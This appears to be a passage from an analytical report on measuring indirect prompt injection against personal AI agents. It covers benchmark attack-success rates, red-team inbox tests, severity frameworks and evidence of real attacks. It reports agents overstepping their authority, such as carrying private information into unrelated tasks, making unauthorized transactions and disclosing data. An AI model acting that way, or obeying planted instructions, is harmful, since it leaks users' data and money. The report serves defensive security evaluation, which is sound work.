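Developers publish many of their test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Several cards include results from the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, which the security testing company Gray Swan runs. Gray Swan developed it with AI companies and two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Gray Swan took the attacks from public contests, choosing ones that worked on multiple models. The attacks are meant to make an agent steal or destroy data, compromise a system or make an unauthorized payment.

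The figures below are the estimated chances that an attacker succeeds at least once within 15 attempts. They come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's July system card for Opus 5.

| Model | Earlier version of the benchmark | Expanded version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Not reported | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
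| GPT-6 Astra | Not reported | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Not reported | 9.2% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |

Opus 5's rate more than doubled between versions of the benchmark because the attacks changed, so results are comparable only within a column, and even there test conditions differ. Gray Swan tested Claude models without their protections against prompt injection, though other safety filters sometimes passed a task to an older Claude model. OpenAI's figure is for a version of Astra with safeguards on. In the earlier version of the benchmark, a single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1 percent of the time. From that rate, the independence formula would predict a 38 percent chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, almost twice the measured rate.

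Muse Spark is the model behind Muse, but this test doesn't show how many of the attacks Muse's second agent, Sentinel, would have stopped. The government institutes helped create the benchmark, but the scores come from Gray Swan's tests and the developers' reports.

Most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 occurred when it operated a graphical interface. The success rate within 15 attempts was 4.1 percent for those tasks, 0.3 percent for coding and zero for tasks that used tools. If other models follow the same pattern, a personal agent may be easier to attack when it works through a website than when it uses a connector.

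OpenAI's own tests also show a large improvement. GPT-Red's indirect attacks succeeded 0.21 percent of the time against Astra, down from 3.77 percent against GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* warns that such percentages describe attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use.

### How OpenAI tested dots

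OpenAI tested dots, which run on Astra, with a simulated inbox. In each of 100 runs, a dot received 334 harmless emails and 166 attacks written by GPT-Red, which had information about the dot's tools and its rules for asking permission. None of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. In a separate test, GPT-Red repeatedly revised one email based on the dot's response to each version. All 2,638 valid attempts failed.

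Zero successes don't prove that the true rate is zero. By a statistical rule of thumb, if *n* independent attempts all fail, the true success rate is below 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence. For 16,600 independent emails, that limit is about 0.02 percent per email. But emails in the same run went to the same dot in the same situation, so they may not be independent. If each run counts as one trial, the limit is about 3 percent per run. The test is encouraging under either assumption, but under the second it could much more easily have missed a weakness.

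Human testers found weaknesses that the automated test had missed. They posed as coworkers, shopping sites and other agents, in settings that included email, calendars and shopping. Dots generally resisted hidden instructions and refused to send data to outside addresses, but the testers found problems with how dots handled sensitive disclosures and asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the confirmation rules, which fixed the problems in the scenarios it retested. It acknowledges that vulnerabilities remain, but says attacks were often hard to reproduce and typically needed a lot of preparation, plus either very permissive user instructions or advanced techniques.

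An attack success rate doesn't measure harm from the agent's own mistakes. OpenAI gave models workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Under the default rules for asking permission, Astra caused an unintended result in 3.0 percent of cases, compared with 8.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI also gave dots a series of related tasks in which the limits of their authority often changed without explanation from the user. With five tasks between the first and last, OpenAI flagged 8.6 percent of samples for moderate overstepping, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one. With ten, the share rose to 19.7 percent. None of the cases was severe by OpenAI's definition. Even moderate overstepping matters for an agent that works for months, because it might mention a medical appointment in an email to the user's employer without an attacker's involvement.

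The Frontier Model Forum wants standard tests of how reliably agents handle sensitive tasks when nobody attacks them. Attacks that build up across several sessions also need better tests. None of the benchmarks in Chu's survey measures them, although some individual studies, such as the one that planted memories by email, do test an agent in a later session.

### From likelihood to risk

An attack that works once in a thousand attempts may be a small or a serious danger, depending on exposure (how many attempts reach an agent) and severity (how much harm each success does). If an attacker emails a million people whose agents read the message, a success rate of 0.1 percent results in 1,000 victims on average.

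This average doesn't depend on whether the attempts are independent, but the pattern of losses does. Many customers' agents run the same model with the same instructions, so an attacker's email may, depending on its wording, fail against almost all of them or work on a large share before the provider reacts. A provider that has seen few losses therefore can't assume they will keep occurring one at a time.

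Attacks on one user's accounts differ in severity. The user may recover a stolen payment but cannot make a leaked medical test result private again. Testers should report each kind of harm separately, because a single attack success rate averaged across both would hide this difference.

OpenAI measured Astra's unintended actions in workplace tests. Rules about when to ask for confirmation reduced unauthorized transactions from 6.8 to 4.3 percent of cases. Users might recover money lost this way, but data disclosure is harder to undo, and its rate barely changed, going from 4.3 to 4.5 percent.

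### What NIST, OWASP and severity scores capture

Security teams use shared vocabularies and scores to describe attacks. In 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a taxonomy that classifies attacks on AI systems by the attacker's goal, abilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the system's life cycle at which they occur. Indirect prompt injection has its own class, and attacks on privacy are separate from attacks that corrupt a system's results or make it unavailable. These categories help researchers compare studies, but they don't rank the victims' losses.

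OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software risks, released a top ten list of risks for AI agents in December 2025. It includes hijacked goals, misused tools, abused identities and permissions, poisoned memory, and exploitation of people's trust in an agent. The list covers most of the attacks on personal agents and is a good checklist for designers. But it describes agents in general, many of which work for businesses, and can't show which risk matters most to a particular person.

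The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives a specific flaw a severity score from 0 to 10. The score rises if an attacker can exploit the flaw remotely, without an account or the user's help. It also rises with the damage to confidentiality, integrity (whether data and actions remain correct) and availability. An agent's settings can change the score considerably. For example, Manifold gave a flaw in Claude for Chrome a higher score when tasks ran without the user's approval.

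CVSS works best for a specific flaw that a developer can fix, such as a missing ownership check in an API. It works less well for a model's general tendency to follow planted instructions, which varies with the wording and the number of attempts. A CVSS severity score also doesn't estimate how likely an attack is.

Suppose a stranger's email causes the three-account user's agent to send a psychiatric diagnosis to the user's former partner.

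| Framework | How it could describe the leak | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's taxonomy | Indirect prompt injection that compromises privacy | How a leaked diagnosis differs from a leaked shopping list |
| OWASP's list for agents | A hijacked goal and a misused tool | What this recipient could do with this information |
| CVSS | A high loss of confidentiality, with little or no loss of integrity or availability | Whether the person can ever undo the harm |

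The current version of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) has an optional field for recovery, but it describes whether a system can restore service after an attack, and it doesn't change the score. An agent can be working normally again within a minute of leaking a patient's diagnosis to a former partner, who will still have it. Organizations can adjust the score to give confidentiality more weight, but the patient usually doesn't choose that weight.

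A provider could record this harm separately by noting whether the user can reverse it and how soon they would notice. It should also note whether the data concerned other people. If a leaked email mentions the illness of the user's sister, a count of affected accounts would include the user but miss the sister.

### Demonstrations, disclosed flaws and confirmed thefts

A successful attack in a laboratory, a flaw in a commercial product and a theft from a customer are different kinds of evidence, though news reports often describe them in similar words.

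| Evidence | What it establishes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory demonstration | The attack works under conditions the researchers chose | PASB, AgentSecBench, planted memories in OpenClaw |
| Disclosed flaw | The attack worked on a real product, usually with the researchers' own accounts | Comet before its release, ShadowLeak, bunq's assistant |
| Attempt outside the laboratory | Someone has tried the method on real users | The 31 companies whose memory prompts Microsoft found |
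| Confirmed theft | An attacker took a real user's data or money through the agent | None reported for ShadowLeak, ZombieAgent or ReLeak |

A company's fix is good evidence that a flaw existed, but it doesn't show that criminals exploited the flaw. Researchers may also have needed long preparation, or a user who pasted in a malicious prompt, and any such condition should be reported with the result. The flaw in the Comet browser differs from the other disclosed flaws because testers found it before the public could use the browser.

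The lack of confirmed thefts is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem, because victims may not trace a theft to their agent. A victim of ShadowLeak, for example, would have had little reason to suspect ChatGPT, and someone whose diagnosis appeared online might blame the clinic.

To confirm that someone stole data through a personal agent, an investigator would need to show that the data was real and that it left through the agent. The same blood test may exist in the clinic's system, the patient's inbox and an insurer's files, and a thief could have copied it from any of them. Often only the agent's provider has logs that could show whether the data came from the agent. Reported losses from AI scams don't measure these thefts, because those scams don't have to involve the victim's agent.
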